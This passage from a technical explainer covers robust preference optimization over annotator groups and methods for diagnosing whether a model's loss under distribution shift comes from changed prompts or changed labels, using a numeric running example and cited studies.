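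A mixture also applies the same proportions to every topic. Suppose half of the contested pairs concern religion and half concern politics, and the new users side with the majority on religion but are evenly split on politics. The share choosing A would be 0.9 on religion and 0.5 on politics, and no single value of $w$ can produce both. Separate proportions for each topic would solve this but would require many more groups, and the groups would be smaller.

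Errors in the group labels shrink the set. If 20% of the annotators in the running example were assigned to the wrong group, only 31% of those labeled as the minority would belong to it. The adversary could then raise the true minority's share to at most 31%, which would lower the share choosing A on contested pairs only to 0.65. Groups that correlate weakly with preferences have the same effect. If one of two equal-sized regions has a 5% minority and the other a 15% minority, mixtures of the regions can only produce shares choosing A between 0.78 and 0.86.

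Clusters of similar texts are a poor substitute for groups of people. Two annotators' conflicting labels for the same pair would probably fall into the same cluster, so changing the clusters' proportions affects how common the pair is but not who judges it. Hu and colleagues let the developer choose the groups, and suggest grouping by when and where the data were collected if nothing better is available. Groups can also be estimated from the data, which worked in Kim, Jo and Chae's experiments on tabular data, but each annotator must then provide enough labels to reveal a pattern.

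Preferences can also change within a group. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate radii for changes in inputs and changes in the relationship between inputs and labels. It measures the second kind of change with an auxiliary model trained on data from another region or period. Examples that this model predicts well count less against the adversary's radius, so the set extends further toward relationships that have already occurred somewhere. A similar set for preferences could let the labels from one country or year move toward those from another. Unlike a ball, this set would have a direction, but only toward preferences already in the data.

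Measured losses are noisy when groups are small. Suppose 20 groups have identical preferences and 100 records each. If individual losses vary as much as in the running example, the highest measured group loss will exceed the true average by about 0.12 by chance, and the adversary will give that group extra weight. Jian and Yang's guarantee improves with more data about as slowly as those for WDPO and KLDPO, and the relevant sample size is the number of records in the smallest group. Ramesh and colleagues' bound implies that the number of training steps grows in proportion to $N/N_g$ for the smallest group, so including a group with 1% of the records requires many more steps.

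Merging similar groups reduces both problems but makes the set less precise. Another option is to limit the adversary. Ramesh and colleagues suggest minimizing a blend that gives weight $\chi$ to the worst group's loss and $1-\chi$ to the average loss. In the running example, if the average uses the training proportions, a $\chi$ of 0.22 has the same effect as capping the minority's share at 30%. They leave open how to choose $\chi$.

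### Finding out which set is needed

Before deployment, a developer can simulate a shift by holding out part of the data, such as one annotator group, the latest months, or all prompts from one source. To choose their radii, Duan and colleagues leave out each region or period in turn, train on the rest, and keep the settings that do best on average on the omitted parts. For preference data, holding out a group also directly tests for missing groups. If the held-out group's loss is well above that of the worst group used in training, mixtures of the training groups probably don't cover it.

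A higher loss on held-out data could come from different prompts, different labels or both. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, show how to separate them. Let $R_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $R_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the expected losses on input $x$ under the old and new labels, where an input would be a prompt together with its response pair. Like Liu, Wang and colleagues' study of tabular data, the method compares the two on inputs common to both datasets. It constructs a shared distribution $S$ of such inputs and splits the total increase into three parts:

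$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_{\text{old}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[R_{\text{old}}]}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{old}}]}_{\text{changed labels}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[R_{\text{new}}]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_{\text{new}}]}_{\text{rare or new inputs}}.$$

To construct $S$, the developer trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the two datasets are the same size, each record is weighted by the probability that it came from the other dataset. Inputs that could have come from either dataset therefore count most. The method needs only enough new labels to measure the model's loss, not enough to train a new model.

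Suppose that in the running example, contested pairs also rise from 30% to 45% of the data when the annotators change. The loss of the ordinary DPO policy then increases by 0.26, from 0.28 to 0.54. The changed labels account for 0.18 of this, harder familiar inputs for 0.02 and the last part for 0.06. The last part is above zero, even though every type of pair is familiar, because contested pairs became more common and the new labels raised the loss on each of them. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two input parts can be somewhat arbitrary, so it is safer to compare their sum with the label part.

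Their experiments on predicting employment show why the distinction matters. A model trained in West Virginia without data on education was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to changed labels, which suggested a missing variable, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. The equivalent for preferences would be to record the annotator's group.

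Two other tests changed only the ages in the training data. When the data contained nobody over 25, most of the drop came from rare or new inputs, and collecting data from all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were overrepresented, familiar but harder inputs explained more of the drop, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. For preferences, the equivalent would be to use a group set over topics when familiar prompts become more common, and to collect new records when the topics are new.

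For raw text, the classifier may distinguish old prompts from new ones too easily, for example because the new ones mention a recent event. The shared distribution would then depend on very few records. Cai and colleagues allow any summary of a record in place of the full input, so a developer could use the topic. Using the annotator's group as the summary tests whether a group set is enough. In the original running example, the new group proportions explain the entire increase in loss, because each group's loss stays the same. If much of the increase remained within the groups, the set would also need to let labels or prompts vary within them.

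A developer should check for changes in labels as well as prompts, even when the main concern is new prompts. Cai and colleagues examined a satellite image classifier trained to make its internal features look the same for old and new images. This training reduced the part of the performance drop due to changed inputs but increased the part due to changed labels, and the classifier did no better overall than an ordinary one.

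Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, offer a test that needs no held-out group. The developer chooses which variables may shift and which must keep their distribution. Within those limits, the method finds the subsample of a given size with the highest expected loss. In a medical example, they let doctors' test ordering vary but kept the distribution of patients' characteristics fixed. If those characteristics could also vary, the worst case would have had a very different age distribution, and the test would no longer have been about changes in test ordering alone.

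In the running example, the test could fix the mix of pair types and let only the annotators' groups vary. The worst 20% of records on contested pairs would then consist of all the minority's records and an equal number from the majority. This is the deployment population, and the loss is 0.43. If everything could vary, the worst 20% would contain every label for B, and the loss would be 1.10. A developer who looked only at the 1.10 figure would greatly overestimate the danger from a change of annotators.

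Subbaswamy and colleagues stress that a dataset can't test a model in situations missing from the data. For example, emergency department records can't show how a model will do in intensive care. Holding out data has the same limit. Duan and colleagues describe an online retailer whose models for predicting which customers would leave became about 7% worse after a "buy one, get two free" campaign. The campaign brought in different customers, and large emailed discounts went from being a sign that a customer would leave to a sign that they would stay. The retailer had never offered more than 20% off before, so holding out any earlier period would not have revealed the change.
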